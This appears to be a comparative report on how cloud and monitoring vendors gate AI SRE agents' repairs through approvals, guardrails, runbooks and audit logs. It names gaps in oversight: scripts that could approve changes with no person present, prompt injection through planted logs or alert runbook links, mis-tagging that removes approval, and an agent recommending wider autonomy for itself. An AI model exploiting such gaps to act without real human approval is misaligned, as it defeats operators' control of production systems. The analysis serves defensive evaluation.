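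The second fault was a missing route to a NAT gateway, which lets machines on a private network reach the internet. The agent's plan to fix it used CreateRoute, which AWS did support. The agent asked for approval, Takayama pressed Approve once, and the agent added the route. He confirmed in the console that the route existed and that the application had recovered.

The first result is more useful to a prospective customer. The agent diagnosed a missing firewall rule, a common cause of connection failures, and wrote down the correct repair but couldn't make it. The customer couldn't have predicted this from the role's permissions. A team that expects the agent to fix a certain kind of fault should therefore rehearse that fault from start to finish, as Takayama did.

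He ran each case once, on faults he had created and already understood, so his test doesn't show how often the agent proposes the wrong change. AWS may also have added operations to its list since August.

The same person asked for the repair and approved it. Azure SRE Agent's roles can separate those two steps. In AWS's process, the approval request appears in the same chat where the operator asked for the change. On 25 November, AWS introduced access profiles, which assign different roles to different groups of users in the agent's web app. A customer might be able to use them to stop junior engineers from approving changes, but an engineer who is allowed to approve changes would still be able to approve their own request.

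### Running a plan in stages

Many repairs take more than one step. To move an application off a failing database, for example, an engineer might increase the capacity of a standby copy, redirect the application to it and then restart the application. Since 2 December, an operator has been able to run such a plan in chat one step at a time and stop it partway.

According to AWS's feature list, the agent proposes the exact operation for each action, the resource it will affect and the steps for undoing it. It checks that the action is safe before running it and confirms afterwards that the problem is gone. This gives the approver more information than a one-line diagnosis. But the agent does these checks itself, so if it has misunderstood the fault, its safety check may rest on the same misunderstanding.

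Stages help most when the first repair gives new information. For example, if the standby database is also slow, the operator can stop before redirecting any traffic. But stages also cause more interruptions, and an approver who has seen three sensible stages may well read the fourth less carefully, though it could contain the riskiest operation.

AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve", but its feature list doesn't specify whether a stage with several operations needs one approval or several. A single approval would be quicker but would make it easier to miss a bad operation among good ones.

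A plan can also include manual steps, which a person completes before the agent continues. These suit operations that the agent can't perform. In Takayama's first case, for example, the operator could add the firewall rule by hand and then return to the plan.

Undoing a change may also require a person. Reversing Takayama's second repair would mean deleting the new route. AWS's examples of forbidden deletions are all larger things, such as servers and tables, so the ban might not cover a single route. If it does, a person would have to delete the route that the agent added. An approver should find out whether the ban applies before relying on the rollback steps in a proposal.

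### Changes outside AWS

Session policies apply only to AWS credentials. For outside services such as GitHub and ServiceNow, the agent uses a connection that the customer has set up. AWS's guide lists the permissions each connection needs.

The connection's permissions therefore set the limit on what the agent can do, and AWS can't narrow them for a single operation as it does with a role's. If a GitHub connection can write to 50 repositories, it can presumably still write to all 50 when the operator has approved a change to only one. Customers can instead restrict the connection itself, for example by choosing read-only access when they register the agent with GitHub through their own private app.

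Customers can also connect their own tools through MCP servers, programs that offer an AI agent functions to call. In its June security guide, AWS warned that such tools may lack the protections of the agent's built-in ones, and advised customers to connect only read-only tools. The guide to directed actions now covers how to classify tools. Read-only actions run without approval by default, so a tool wrongly marked as read-only might be able to change a system without approval.

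Since July, AWS's agent has been able to write and run its own code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, during investigations. That code could attempt almost any operation, including changes that bypass the approval step, so AWS filters the sandbox's requests to AWS services, allowing only reads.

### What AWS records about an approval

Approvals are sent through the same API as chat messages. When the agent needs approval, it pauses, and the service sends a request with identifiers for the paused work. According to AWS's *SendMessageContext*, the web app or any other program the customer uses resumes the work by sending a new message with those identifiers and the decision. AWS's *ApprovalAction* defines the five fields of that decision.

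| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| action | APPROVED or REJECTED |
| approvalId | The approval request that the decision answers |
| interruptId | The point at which the agent paused |
| toolUseId | The tool call that needed approval |
| buttonText | The label on the button, such as "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" or "Reject" |

The label "Approve Broader" suggests that an operator can sometimes approve more than the operation under review. AWS's reference doesn't define the term. It might cover the same operation on similar resources (such as every route table in a network), related operations on one resource, or repeats of the same operation later in the conversation.

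The record's action field has only two values, so "exact" and "broader" approvals both count as APPROVED. AWS describes the button text as optional, auxiliary context, which suggests that the service determines the approval's breadth some other way, perhaps from the identifiers. A broader approval would still be limited to the role's permissions and AWS's list of supported operations, and it couldn't allow a deletion. But it could add more to the session policy than the one operation the agent proposed. Takayama reported only a button marked Approve.

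"Approve Exact" is the cautious choice until AWS defines the broader option. To see the difference, a customer could try both in a test account and compare the session policies in the AWS console.

The interface also lets software give the approval. A script that receives the agent's request has all the identifiers it needs to send back APPROVED, and none of the five fields shows whether a person made the decision. Unless AWS makes some further check, a customer could build an automatic approver and run the agent autonomously, despite the rule that "every change needs your approval". Microsoft offers a ready-made automatic approver for its own agent.

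The script would need to sign in as someone entitled to approve. According to AWS's *SendMessage*, the service takes the user's identity from the signed-in session and ignores any name in the message, so one operator can't record an approval under another's name. An audit would therefore identify the person whose session the script used, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the person wasn't present when the script gave the approval.

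Approvals and rejections go through the same call, and AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records every call to the agent with the caller and the time. If the log keeps the action field, a customer could count both and calculate an approval rate. As in Azure's log, requests that nobody answers would be missing.

As with Azure's log, the time between an approval request and the decision could roughly indicate how carefully the approver reviewed the request. The required format of approvalId matches UUID version 7, a standard identifier that begins with its creation time in milliseconds. If AWS follows the standard and creates the identifier when the agent asks for approval, a customer could subtract that time from the time of the decision. No field records which evidence the approver opened or why they decided as they did.

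### Google Cloud

Google Cloud's closest counterpart is Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant built into its console. The investigation feature that Google previewed in 2025 examined logs, metrics and configuration, suggested probable causes and recommended fixes. Users had to carry out the fixes themselves, so there was no approval step.

Google may have since given the assistant write actions, so customers should check its current permissions before assuming it can only advise.

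## How do Datadog and other monitoring vendors gate fixes?

Datadog's agent, Bits, can change a customer's infrastructure only when a guardrail covers both the action and the resource. The guardrail also determines whether Bits needs a person's approval. Elastic gives customers the parts to build their own approval step. Splunk's agent writes a repair plan and involves the user in carrying it out.

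### Datadog's products and their status

Datadog's agent for investigating alerts was called Bits AI SRE when it became generally available and is now called Bits Investigation. Customers may still see the old name. *Meet the new Bits Investigation*, by Green, Tai and Bujnowski, uses the new name in its text and the old one in its captions. Other products act on the agent's findings.

| Product | What it does | Release status |
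|---|---|---|
| Bits Investigation | Looks for the cause of an alert | Generally available since December 2025 |
| Bits Code | Writes code fixes | Generally available by June 2026 |
| Bits Remediation | Acts on the findings of an investigation | Partly in preview |
| Bits Infrastructure Operations | Looks for common infrastructure faults and fixes them before they become incidents | In preview as of June 2026 |

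The June statuses come from Datadog's *DASH 2026* (2026), a guide to the announcements at its annual conference. Bits Remediation was also in preview then. The product's documentation, *Bits Remediation*, now labels only autonomous remediation and actions on AWS as previews, so one-click changes to Kubernetes have apparently left preview. An earlier version of the documentation labeled every one-click action a preview and listed no autonomous mode.

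Datadog expanded Bits again on 30 November (EconoTimes, *Datadog Expands Bits AI, Adds AI Control Plane as Shares Rise 3.22%*, 2026). Bits can now go from the first alert to recovery without a person managing each step, according to *Datadog gives Bits AI autonomy & adds control plane* (Lagonsin, 2026). The documentation described here predates that launch, so autonomous remediation may no longer be a preview.

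### Code fixes, messages and infrastructure changes

When an investigation traces a fault to the code, Datadog's Bits Code writes a fix automatically unless the customer has turned this off. By default, the user reads the changed lines and then creates the pull request. A setting called auto-push lets Bits open the pull request without that first review, but Datadog still expects an engineer to review and merge it.

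When the fault is a slow database query, Datadog gives reviewers benchmark results as well as an explanation. It tests the rewritten query on a simulated copy of the customer's database structure and puts the results in the pull request.

Bits can also send Slack messages, open incidents and Jira tickets, and page engineers. Datadog calls these triage actions. Bits fills in the text from its investigation, and the user reviews it and runs the action. Azure SRE Agent sends messages without this review step.

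Infrastructure actions, such as rolling back a Kubernetes deployment or rebooting a server, have three modes:

- **Manual recommendation.** Bits suggests a command, and the user copies it and runs it with their own tools.
- **One-click action.** Bits prepares the change and waits for someone to press Approve, in Datadog or in Slack. This is Datadog's version of Review mode.
- **Autonomous remediation.** Bits makes the change without waiting, provided that a guardrail marked Allow covers it.

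One of Datadog's screenshots shows a one-click fix for the same deployment in four production clusters (separate groups of machines), with an Approve button for each cluster. An engineer can patch one cluster and see whether it recovers before patching the others. The design also makes it easy to approve all four fixes after reading only the first proposal.

### How the guardrails work

A Datadog guardrail both allows Bits to take an action and sets the approval rule for it. If no guardrail covers an infrastructure action, Bits can't run it even with a person's approval, though it can presumably still suggest the command. In Azure SRE Agent's Autonomous mode, an action that matches no rule goes ahead if the agent has permission, so forgetting to write a rule is riskier there than in Datadog.

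Customers can limit a guardrail by resource type, action type, environment and tag, according to Hsiao, Kalish and Vaidyanathan in *Remediate issues autonomously with Bits Infrastructure Operations*. The resource types are Kubernetes, hosts (individual machines), serverless functions and ECS, Amazon's service for running containers. Tags are labels that customers attach to resources, such as "env:prod" for production or "service:checkout-api" for a single service.

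Because guardrails rely on tags, a tagging mistake can remove the approval step. If someone copies a configuration file from staging, where teams test software before release, and forgets to change its tag, Bits could treat a production service as a staging one. A customer who plans to allow autonomous changes in staging should first check that every production resource has the right tag.

A separate permission layer may catch such mistakes. Bits can change a Kubernetes cluster through the Datadog Agent, a program that customers install on their own machines. Datadog offers Execution Policies that allow or deny particular actions run through the Agent and can restrict them to chosen namespaces, the named sections of a cluster. If these policies also govern Bits, a policy that allows changes only in the staging namespaces would block a change to the mislabeled production service.

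Datadog tells customers who want Execution Policies to install the program manually. The guided installer is the quickest route, but when someone turns on "Enable Agent to take action" there, the program uses a different authorization system, called Connections.

Datadog supplies templates called Conservative, Balanced and Permissive so that customers don't have to write every guardrail themselves. Hsiao and colleagues name the templates but don't list their rules. Customers can infer from the names how much Bits may do alone, but not whether "Balanced" lets it restart a production server. They should read the rules a template creates before relying on it.

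### One memory fix under two guardrails

Hsiao and colleagues give the example of a team that could write one guardrail letting Bits raise the checkout service's memory limit in staging without asking, and another requiring approval for the same change in production.

Suppose the service has a memory limit of 512 MB but sometimes needs 600 MB. Kubernetes stops any container that exceeds its limit and records the error as OOMKilled, for "out of memory". Bits investigates and prepares a patch that raises the limit to 1,024 MB.

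| Step | Staging: Bits may act alone | Production: approval required |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Bits doesn't wait | Bits lists the proposal in Datadog and can send it to Slack |
| Decision | The team made it when it wrote the guardrail | An authorized user approves the patch or leaves it |
| Change | Bits applies the patch | Bits applies the patch after approval |
| Afterward | Bits reports a low-priority issue that the team can review | The engineer can ask Bits to verify the result |

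Without any guardrail for this change, Bits couldn't apply the patch in either environment.

Datadog's walkthrough of this example contains a mistake. The fault occurs in a staging workload, yet Bits asks for approval "because the production guardrail requires approval". Under the guardrails Datadog describes, Bits should have patched staging without asking. Customers can easily make the same mistake when writing rules, so triggering a harmless fault in each environment is a useful way to check which rule applies.

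The patch changes only the running system. If the configuration file in the code repository still sets the memory limit to 512 MB, the next release may restore that limit and bring the fault back. Bits can therefore open a pull request that updates the file, which gives the team a second review of the same change. The service is working again by then, so the reviewer has time to ask why it needs so much memory.

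In a separate Datadog guide to repairing Kubernetes errors, also titled *Bits Remediation*, the same fix begins with the pull request. The user opens the faulty workload, sets the new memory limit, chooses the repository and reviews the proposed change. They then confirm that Bits Code has found the right file and create the pull request, which somebody still has to merge. Because the user sets the limit, they have a reason to check how much memory the service normally uses.

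After a fix, the user can click Verify Resolution to check whether the original problem is gone. Datadog warns that verifying too early may show "Not resolved yet" because the check still counts errors from before the change.

A fix can also pass its check without solving the problem. If the checkout service has a memory leak, meaning it keeps taking memory without releasing it, a higher memory limit only postpones the next crash. If the service leaks 50 MB an hour, the extra 512 MB would last about ten hours. In the meantime, the monitor would return to normal and the issue would look resolved.

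Bits Infrastructure Operations can also review changes that developers propose. When a developer opens a pull request that changes a Kubernetes configuration, Bits compares it with data from the live service and comments on any risk, such as a new processor limit that is lower than the service's regular peak. The developer then decides whether to accept the suggested correction.

### Approvers, silence and records

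In Datadog, administrators choose which actions Bits can take and who must approve them. Hsiao and colleagues say that "an authorized user" approves a fix but don't name a role. Since people can also approve fixes from Slack, a customer should test whether someone in the channel without that authority can approve one.

Engineers can also use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to handle open issues, including those that need approval. This may suit engineers who already use Claude Code, but it puts a second AI agent between the approver and the change. If Claude Code can send the approval, the customer also depends on Claude Code's settings to ensure that a person made the decision.

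When nobody responds to an approval request, Bits waits, and Hsiao and colleagues mention no deadline or escalation to another engineer. Bits ranks waiting issues by their effect on the business, which helps the next person who looks, but the ranking doesn't alert anyone. A late approval can also be wrong, for example if a team approves the memory patch in the morning without noticing that a colleague fixed the underlying fault overnight.

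Datadog's Action History lists every action Bits has taken. Each entry gives the start and end time, the guardrail that covered the action, the person or process that initiated it and a link to the investigation. These records would help an auditor find out why Bits changed a server. The auditor probably couldn't calculate an approval rate from them, because proposals that people rejected or ignored never became actions. Bits also tracks repeated approvals and uses them to suggest that a team let it make the same fix without approval.

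### Automations that customers build in Datadog

Customers can also use Bits inside their own automated workflows. Green and colleagues describe one that starts an investigation, retrieves the findings and then carries out a follow-up step such as a rollback. The customer decides whether to require approval before that step. Datadog requires a guardrail for actions that Bits takes, but this rule may not cover a rollback that the workflow performs.

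Datadog also offers a kit for building custom agents. These agents can use only the tools the customer has added, and the customer can lock a tool's settings in advance, as in Datadog's example of restricting a Slack tool to one channel. These controls limit what an agent can do, but they don't make it ask for approval before acting. A team that moves a repair from Bits to a custom agent or workflow should check that the repair still requires approval.

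### Elastic's approval step

Elastic leaves customers to build the whole approval process themselves. Its tutorial *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* shows how to do this with Elastic Workflows, a tool that runs a fixed series of steps. The central step, waitForInput, pauses the workflow until someone fills in a form.

In the tutorial, an online shop's checkout fails because one server, checkout-worker-07, is using out-of-date prices from its cache, a store of temporary data. The workflow goes through these steps:

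1. It searches the last 30 minutes of logs for the failure.
2. An AI agent investigates the cause and assesses whether clearing the cache fits the evidence.
3. The workflow saves the agent's analysis in a case, Elastic's record of an incident.
4. It pauses and asks a reviewer whether to clear the cache on that server.
5. If the reviewer approves, it records a simulated repair, searches the logs again and adds the result to the case. If the reviewer declines, it records the decision and does nothing else.

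The person who writes the workflow chooses the repair, so the agent can't substitute another one. This is a form of runbook scoping, and it makes the proposal easy to understand. But the same approval form appears whatever the agent concludes. If the agent found that the cache was fine, the reviewer would have to open the case to learn that.

Elastic argues that an approval should tie together five things in one record. Its sample workflow handles some of them better than others.

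| Part of the record | What Elastic recommends | What the sample workflow does |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Show what led to the proposal | Shows the number of matching log entries and points to the case |
| Action | Name the exact action, target and expected effect | Names the server, the cache and the expected effect |
| Person | Record who decided, and when | Asks for a yes or no and optional notes |
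| Deadline | Let old requests expire | Sets a 30-minute limit for the whole workflow |
| Result | Record what ran and whether it worked | Adds a count of recent failures to the case |

The sample form has no field for the reviewer's name, though Elastic may store the signed-in user elsewhere. One of Elastic's suggested additions posts a Slack message that begins "Approved by" but then inserts the reviewer's notes instead of their name. A customer who copies the example should replace the notes with the user's identity.

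waitForInput has no time limit of its own and waits forever by default. The sample's 30-minute limit covers both the investigation and the wait, so if the agent takes five minutes to find the cause, the reviewer has 25 to decide. Elastic tells customers to test what happens when the time runs out and never to treat a missing response as approval.

The workflow's check after the repair has the same weakness as clicking Datadog's Verify Resolution too early. It searches the previous five minutes of logs immediately after the repair, so nearly all the failures it counts would have happened before the repair, and a successful repair could look like a failed one. Adding a five-minute pause before the search would solve this.

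Elastic's customers build the approval step themselves, so they can make mistakes in it. In the sample workflow, each step that should follow an approval has its own condition checking that the reviewer said yes. If an engineer adds a real repair without that condition, the workflow will run the repair even after the reviewer declines. Customers can catch this error by running the workflow once and declining. Datadog's guardrails don't depend on the customer adding a condition to every action.

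Any authorized reviewer can answer a paused request, which helps when the first person is asleep. Elastic warns that a team with many paused workflows will need an inbox showing the age, owner and severity of each one. Paused workflows stay in the history, so a customer could count the requests that nobody answered. An approval rate based on Azure's or AWS's logs would leave those requests out. Reviewers can answer on screen or through an API, so a customer would need to check that a script hadn't given the approvals, as with AWS.

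### Splunk's guided plan

Splunk's agent investigates an alert and then writes a step-by-step plan, which might recommend a configuration change, a rollback or a particular runbook. Sheppard writes in *AI SRE* that the plan keeps the user "in the loop for authentication and action". This suggests that the user signs in and starts the change, but it is unclear whether they make the repair with their own tools, which would probably involve a closer look at the system, or authorize Splunk to make it.

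Splunk's agent gives users material for a careful review by testing several explanations, showing which ones it ruled out and supporting its conclusion with evidence. By comparison, the approval form in Elastic's sample shows only a count of log entries and refers the reviewer to the case for the reasoning.

Sheppard doesn't describe an approval form, a deadline or a record of who decided. A customer who needs these can add them to the tool that makes the change. For example, if the plan calls for a new configuration, the customer can require a pull request, and the code repository will record who approved it and when.

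## How do PagerDuty and similar products confine an agent to prepared runbooks?

PagerDuty's SRE Agent, now called Paige, relies mostly on runbook scoping, which means it chooses from prepared procedures instead of composing its own commands. It recommends one of the customer's existing workflows, and the responder (the engineer handling the incident) runs it. PagerDuty also advertises that the agent can carry out a fix alone, but the company's October 2026 manual doesn't describe a setting for this.

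### A database restart with one free parameter

Suppose an online shop keeps its database on three servers. The main server, db-1, records orders, while db-2 and db-3 hold copies that answer product searches. Sometimes a copy freezes and needs a restart. An engineer writes a runbook for this with one parameter, the server's name, and five steps:

1. Stop if the name is anything other than db-2 or db-3.
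2. Stop if the other copy isn't working properly.
3. Send all searches to the other copy.
4. Restart the named server.
5. Once that server has caught up with db-1, let it answer searches again.

The runbook uses an account that can perform only the runbook's steps. The agent fills in the name, but it can't add a step, skip a check or use the account for anything else. If an attacker plants a log entry telling the agent to delete the customer records, the agent has no runbook that would do it.

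The agent here can only restart db-2 or db-3, and the engineer can test both actions before an outage. Even 20 runbooks with five permitted values each would allow only 100 actions. Nobody could list every possible action for an agent that composes its own commands.

The limit depends on how well the script checks the parameter. If the script skipped step 1 and pasted whatever text it received into a command line, the agent could send "db-2" followed by a second command that it wrote itself, and the server might run both.

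The agent still makes three choices that can go wrong:

- **The procedure.** Searches are slow because a new release sends the database a badly written query. Restarting db-2 doesn't help, and db-3 has to do all the work in the meantime.
- **The target.** db-3 has frozen, but the alert names db-2, which has slowed down under the work of both. The agent asks to restart db-2. Step 2 prevents this. Without it, the restart would take both copies offline.
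- **The moment.** The agent restarts db-2 while it is making the nightly backup, and the backup fails. The runbook has no step that checks for backups, because the engineer didn't think of it.

The agent could also restart db-2 every ten minutes, passing every check each time, without fixing the underlying fault. To prevent this, the runbook should also limit restarts to one per hour.

Choosing the wrong procedure is the hardest error to guard against, because the choice depends on the diagnosis, which the runbook's steps can't check. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, said in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that language models still struggle to tell correlation from causation when they look for the cause of an outage. For example, a surge in traffic might slow the searches and raise db-2's memory use at the same time. An agent that blames the memory would restart db-2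 during the surge, when the shop needs it most.

If the team has already tested a runbook, the approver can concentrate on the agent's choices and doesn't need to read the commands. The approval request therefore has to show which server the agent chose and why.

### Where PagerDuty keeps the procedures

PagerDuty's closest equivalent to the database runbook is an Automation Action. PagerDuty describes Automation Actions as a library of defined diagnostic and repair jobs that responders can run at the push of a button. The jobs run on Rundeck, which is PagerDuty software. Whoever creates an action chooses the job, its arguments, the services it belongs to and the teams that may run it, according to Rundeck's *Automated Diagnostics*.

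The author also chooses a runner, a program inside the customer's firewall that PagerDuty uses to reach production systems. The agent therefore doesn't need the database password. If the author attaches the restart job to the database service, responders see it only for incidents on that service.

PagerDuty lets a job take its parameters, such as the server's name, from fields in the incident record, which can hold data from the alert. This saves typing and avoids misspellings, but in the case of the frozen db-3 it would fill in the wrong server, db-2.

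IBM's monitoring product, Instana, has a similar feature. According to IBM's *Running actions*, before running an action, the user can change a value that came from the alert. An action's author can also hide a parameter from the user. That suits a technical setting that nobody should change, but if the target were hidden, the approver couldn't see which server was about to restart.

PagerDuty's jobs can run without a responder or an agent if a customer sets Event Orchestration, PagerDuty's rule system for incoming alerts, to start them automatically. A team that requires approval when the agent proposes a restart might forget that an alert rule can start the same job unattended. Checks inside the job apply no matter how it starts.

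### The workflows that the agent recommends

PagerDuty's agent recommends incident workflows, which can do more than make repairs. A workflow combines triggers, actions and connections to other services, according to PagerDuty's *Incident Workflows*. The actions include searching logs, opening Jira tickets and running JavaScript code. Responders need to know what a workflow contains before they can judge the agent's recommendation, because one workflow may only notify people while another with a similar name changes the production system.

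Russo (2026) describes the process in *SRE Agent Enhancements*. The agent investigates the incident, compares it with the workflows the customer has configured, and recommends the best fit, with its reasoning. The responder reviews the recommendation and runs the workflow. The agent then confirms that the fix worked and marks the incident resolved.

This combines runbook scoping with a form of propose and wait, but the best available workflow may still be the wrong one. If a team has a workflow for restarting a database replica but none for rolling back a release, the agent might recommend the restart for a fault that the release caused. The team can test for this by creating a fault that none of its workflows can fix and checking whether the agent still recommends a workflow.

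The agent may also miss a warning that a person would see, because it analyzes only the first 2,000 characters of each incident note, according to PagerDuty's manual, *Paige (SRE Agent)*. If an engineer ends a longer note with "don't restart db-2 until the backup finishes", the agent may recommend the restart. Teams should put such warnings first or, preferably, make them checks in the runbook.

### What "approved" means

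PagerDuty says on its product page, *Resolve incidents faster with SRE Agent*, that the agent runs "your approved automations". This could mean that a responder approves each run, or that an engineer approved the procedure when adding it to the library. In the second case, an engineer might approve a database runbook in June without knowing that the agent would use it during a backup in October.

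Other PagerDuty sales material, the *PD Reliability Platform* listing on AWS Marketplace (Amazon's software store), says customers decide whether the agent "runs the fix end to end or waits for your sign-off". The listing also says the platform can restart services and repair Kubernetes systems. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *PagerDuty launches Paige AI agent & PD Labs in ANZ*, the agent acts autonomously in "lower-risk situations".

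Neither source explains who decides that a situation is lower-risk. If the customer classifies each workflow in advance, the arrangement would resemble Datadog's guardrails. If the agent assesses the risk during the incident, a mistaken diagnosis could also lead it to underestimate that risk. For example, an agent that misclassifies db-3 as healthy would rate a restart of db-2 as safe.

The manual names only five specific capabilities. Four look up incidents or services, and the fifth adds a note to an incident. It also describes buttons for tasks such as searching logs and generating a playbook. It doesn't describe a choice between acting and waiting, a deadline for approval or a record of who approved a fix.

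The agent can presumably restart a server only through a workflow or an automation job, so customers need to inspect those. Before relying on the autonomous option, a buyer should ask PagerDuty to show the setting, its default and what happens when nobody answers.

### Who can use the agent and its runbooks

PagerDuty's access controls deal with several different things:

- Administrators can choose which teams may use PagerDuty's AI features.
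- The author of an Automation Action chooses which teams may run it.
- A customer connecting an outside service, such as a log store, decides whether the agent may use that connection.
- Only someone with the Manager or Admin role can put the agent on an escalation policy, the list that determines whom PagerDuty pages and in what order.

Besides choosing which teams can use the agent, a customer has to decide whether each action and workflow is safe for the agent to run.

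IBM separates these powers more clearly. IBM's *Managing actions* lists one permission for creating or changing actions, another for the policies that govern automation, and a third for running actions. These permissions also apply to API tokens, which let other software use Instana. A customer could therefore let an agent run the database restart but not change it.

A fourth IBM permission allows deleting the history of past runs. Neither the agent nor the people who approve its work need this permission, and someone investigating a bad restart would want that history intact.

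Agents from other companies can also reach PagerDuty's workflows. Microsoft has published instructions for connecting Azure SRE Agent to PagerDuty. The agent gets the same permissions there as the user account whose token it uses, so if an administrator supplies their own token, it may be able to do far more than run a few workflows. A separate account with a limited role would be safer.

Azure's Review mode may not require approval for a PagerDuty workflow, because it covers Azure infrastructure operations and the workflow runs outside Azure. The customer can add an approval requirement for the PagerDuty tools in Azure SRE Agent.

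### Who approves a runbook that the agent wrote

PagerDuty's agent can write a playbook, a list of steps for resolving a recurring problem. PagerDuty advises customers to request one after each incident, check that it is accurate and complete, and copy "the approved version" to their knowledge base. PagerDuty doesn't specify who should check it, so the responder who asked for the playbook could approve it alone.

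The agent also keeps a playbook in its own memory, which PagerDuty calls the Scratchpad. It updates this playbook automatically from past incidents, and the manual doesn't mention any approval before the agent uses the new version. Customers can inspect and correct the memory through an API, but correcting only the copy in the knowledge base may leave the mistake in the agent's memory.

PagerDuty's agent could also save a wrong diagnosis. In Russo's example, the agent itself confirms that the fix worked and resolves the incident, and resolving an incident prompts it to save what it has learned. Suppose a responder restarts db-2 at 3:10 on the agent's recommendation, and searches speed up at 3:12 because a surge in traffic has ended. The agent may save the restart as the solution and recommend it again during the next surge. PagerDuty asks responders to report steps that failed, but they may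 not report the restart because it appeared to work.

If an agent can act only through existing workflows and jobs, a generated playbook doesn't let it take any new actions. The playbook is text that can influence which procedure the agent recommends, but somebody has to turn its steps into a workflow or job before the agent can run them.

That is the best point for a review. Someone who didn't handle the incident should check the diagnosis, test the procedure on a non-production system, and add limits such as a list of permitted servers. A team that keeps its runbooks in a code repository can do this review through required pull requests. Later changes need the same review, because the original approval doesn't cover steps added afterward.

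Customers should also review the skills they give the agent. According to *New enhancements to PagerDuty's SRE Agent* (Russo, 2026), these contain custom instructions, scripts and specialist knowledge. Teams can create them in PagerDuty or with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so one AI system may write instructions for another. A skill that recommends restarting a slow database could cause as many bad restarts as a faulty playbook.

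PagerDuty's agent automatically opens any runbook links it finds in an alert. An attacker who can alter an alert might therefore direct the agent to a false runbook, which is a form of prompt injection. If the customer has confined the agent to prepared procedures, the false runbook can make it choose the wrong one, but can't add to the procedures it is allowed to run.

### What PagerDuty planned and what it released

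In March 2026, PagerDuty announced two stages for its agent. It would first be a "virtual responder" that starts investigating without being asked, and then a "fully autonomous responder" that presumably also carries out repairs.

| Plan | Target for early access | What PagerDuty had released by early November |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual responder | Second quarter of 2026 | Early access through incident workflows by 6 May and through escalation policies on 31 July |
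| Fully autonomous responder | Second half of 2026 | An agent, launched in November, that PagerDuty describes as able to act alone in lower-risk situations |

The July date comes from PagerDuty's *SRE Agent on Escalation Policies now available for Early Access* (2026). It is the last day of PagerDuty's fiscal quarter, a month after the calendar quarter ended. By August, Russo was listing the workflow version as generally available, although the October manual still labels both versions early access.

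The version of PagerDuty's agent for escalation policies is more cautious than the one the company first described. Its spring announcement, *The Path to Autonomous Operations*, said the agent would be the "first line of defense" and would investigate "before paging a human". PagerDuty's *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy* now says the agent works in parallel with human responders and doesn't delay the page. The engineer still wakes up, but finds an investigation under way. Because the engineer has been paged anyway, the agent doesn't have to wake anyone to ask for approval.

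The status of the fully autonomous responder is less clear. In its spring announcement, PagerDuty promised that customers could decide whether the agent acts on its recommendations or waits. PagerDuty's *Platform Release Notes* (2026) list agent skills as generally available from 21 September, but have no entry for an autonomous responder between 4 September and 2 October.

Kelly (2026) reported in *‘This is a massive change’* that PagerDuty launched the agent under the name Paige in early November and rebranded the platform around it. Lagonsin mentions autonomous repairs in an account of the launch, but not whether they were in early access or open to every customer. PagerDuty had therefore announced something close to its second stage before the end of the year, but its October manual didn't explain how a customer would turn it on.

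### Edwin AI with Ansible

LogicMonitor, another monitoring company, has connected its Edwin AI agent to Red Hat's Ansible Automation Platform. In *From incident insight to governed action with LogicMonitor Edwin AI*, Poda (2026) explains that Edwin AI supplies the diagnosis and Ansible provides the means to act on it.

Ansible is widely used software for configuring and maintaining computers. Its playbooks are files that list the steps of a procedure. On Red Hat's platform, a job template ties a playbook to a set of machines and the credentials for reaching them, and can restrict a parameter to a list of choices. The database runbook would fit this design well, because an administrator could offer db-2 and db-3 as the only choices and keep the password in the platform.

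Ansible's workflows can also include a step that waits for a person's approval. An administrator might reasonably include it for restarting a database and omit it for collecting logs. A buyer can't tell from the phrase "governed action" whether a workflow has this step, and so has to check each workflow that Edwin AI can start.

The main attraction for existing Ansible customers is that their engineers may already know how the playbooks behave from years of use. PagerDuty offers a similar advantage to customers with a library of automation jobs.

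A runbook that is safe for an experienced engineer may not be safe for an agent. For example, an engineer might know that a database is backed up at 2 a.m. and wait for the backup to finish, so nobody has needed to add a check to the runbook. Before letting an agent use an existing runbook, a team should ask the people who normally run it when they choose not to run it.

### Do better agents still need runbooks?

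Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues that some uses of runbooks are becoming obsolete. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that specialist AI SRE companies used very long prompts and runbooks to compensate for weak models, and that those instructions can get in the way as models improve.

Cognition's agent found and repaired every fault in SREGym, a benchmark that reproduces real production faults in live test systems. At Reducto, a Cognition customer, it often fixes medium-severity problems before paging an engineer. These results are good evidence that a strong agent doesn't need a person to write out how to diagnose each fault.

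Cognition's criticism concerns runbooks as instructions, so it is weaker evidence for letting the agent run any command. Even an excellent agent will sometimes misunderstand the problem, and runbook scoping limits what it can change when it does. A customer can let the agent investigate freely and still allow it to perform only the two database restarts.

Confining an agent to runbooks slows the repair when no runbook fits. If db-1 fails, the shop can't take orders, and an agent that can only restart the copies has to report the cause and wait for an engineer. The team could write a runbook for switching orders to db-2, but a mistaken switch might lose recent orders, so the team may prefer to wait for an engineer.

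## When do vendors advise letting the agent act without asking, and does the advice hold?

Microsoft and Datadog advise customers to require approval at first, then stop requiring it for fixes that people keep approving. That is a cautious way to start, but a run of approvals is weak evidence that a fix is safe, because the approvers may be missing mistakes. Records of how the fixes turned out are better evidence.

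### The advice

Microsoft tells customers to start in Review mode, watch Azure SRE Agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous for the patterns they are "always approving". Another version of the page has "consistently approve", which would presumably include a fix the team has denied once or twice. Neither version gives a minimum number of approvals. In *Execute Mitigations*, Microsoft calls this approach "graduated trust".

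Microsoft recommends Autonomous mode for daily health checks, cost and usage reports, and faults in staging and development systems. Health checks and reports mostly read data, so the advice to let the agent make changes without asking applies mainly to staging and development. Success there is limited evidence of how the agent will perform in production, where a restart that was harmless in staging might empty hundreds of shopping carts.

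Datadog's advice is similar. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that teams start by reviewing and approving what Bits proposes, then expand automation as they gain confidence. Bits, the agent that these approvals are supposed to check, can also recommend the expansion itself. If a team has approved the same class of fix "several times", Bits can recommend a guardrail that lets it make that fix without asking, within a scope the team chooses.

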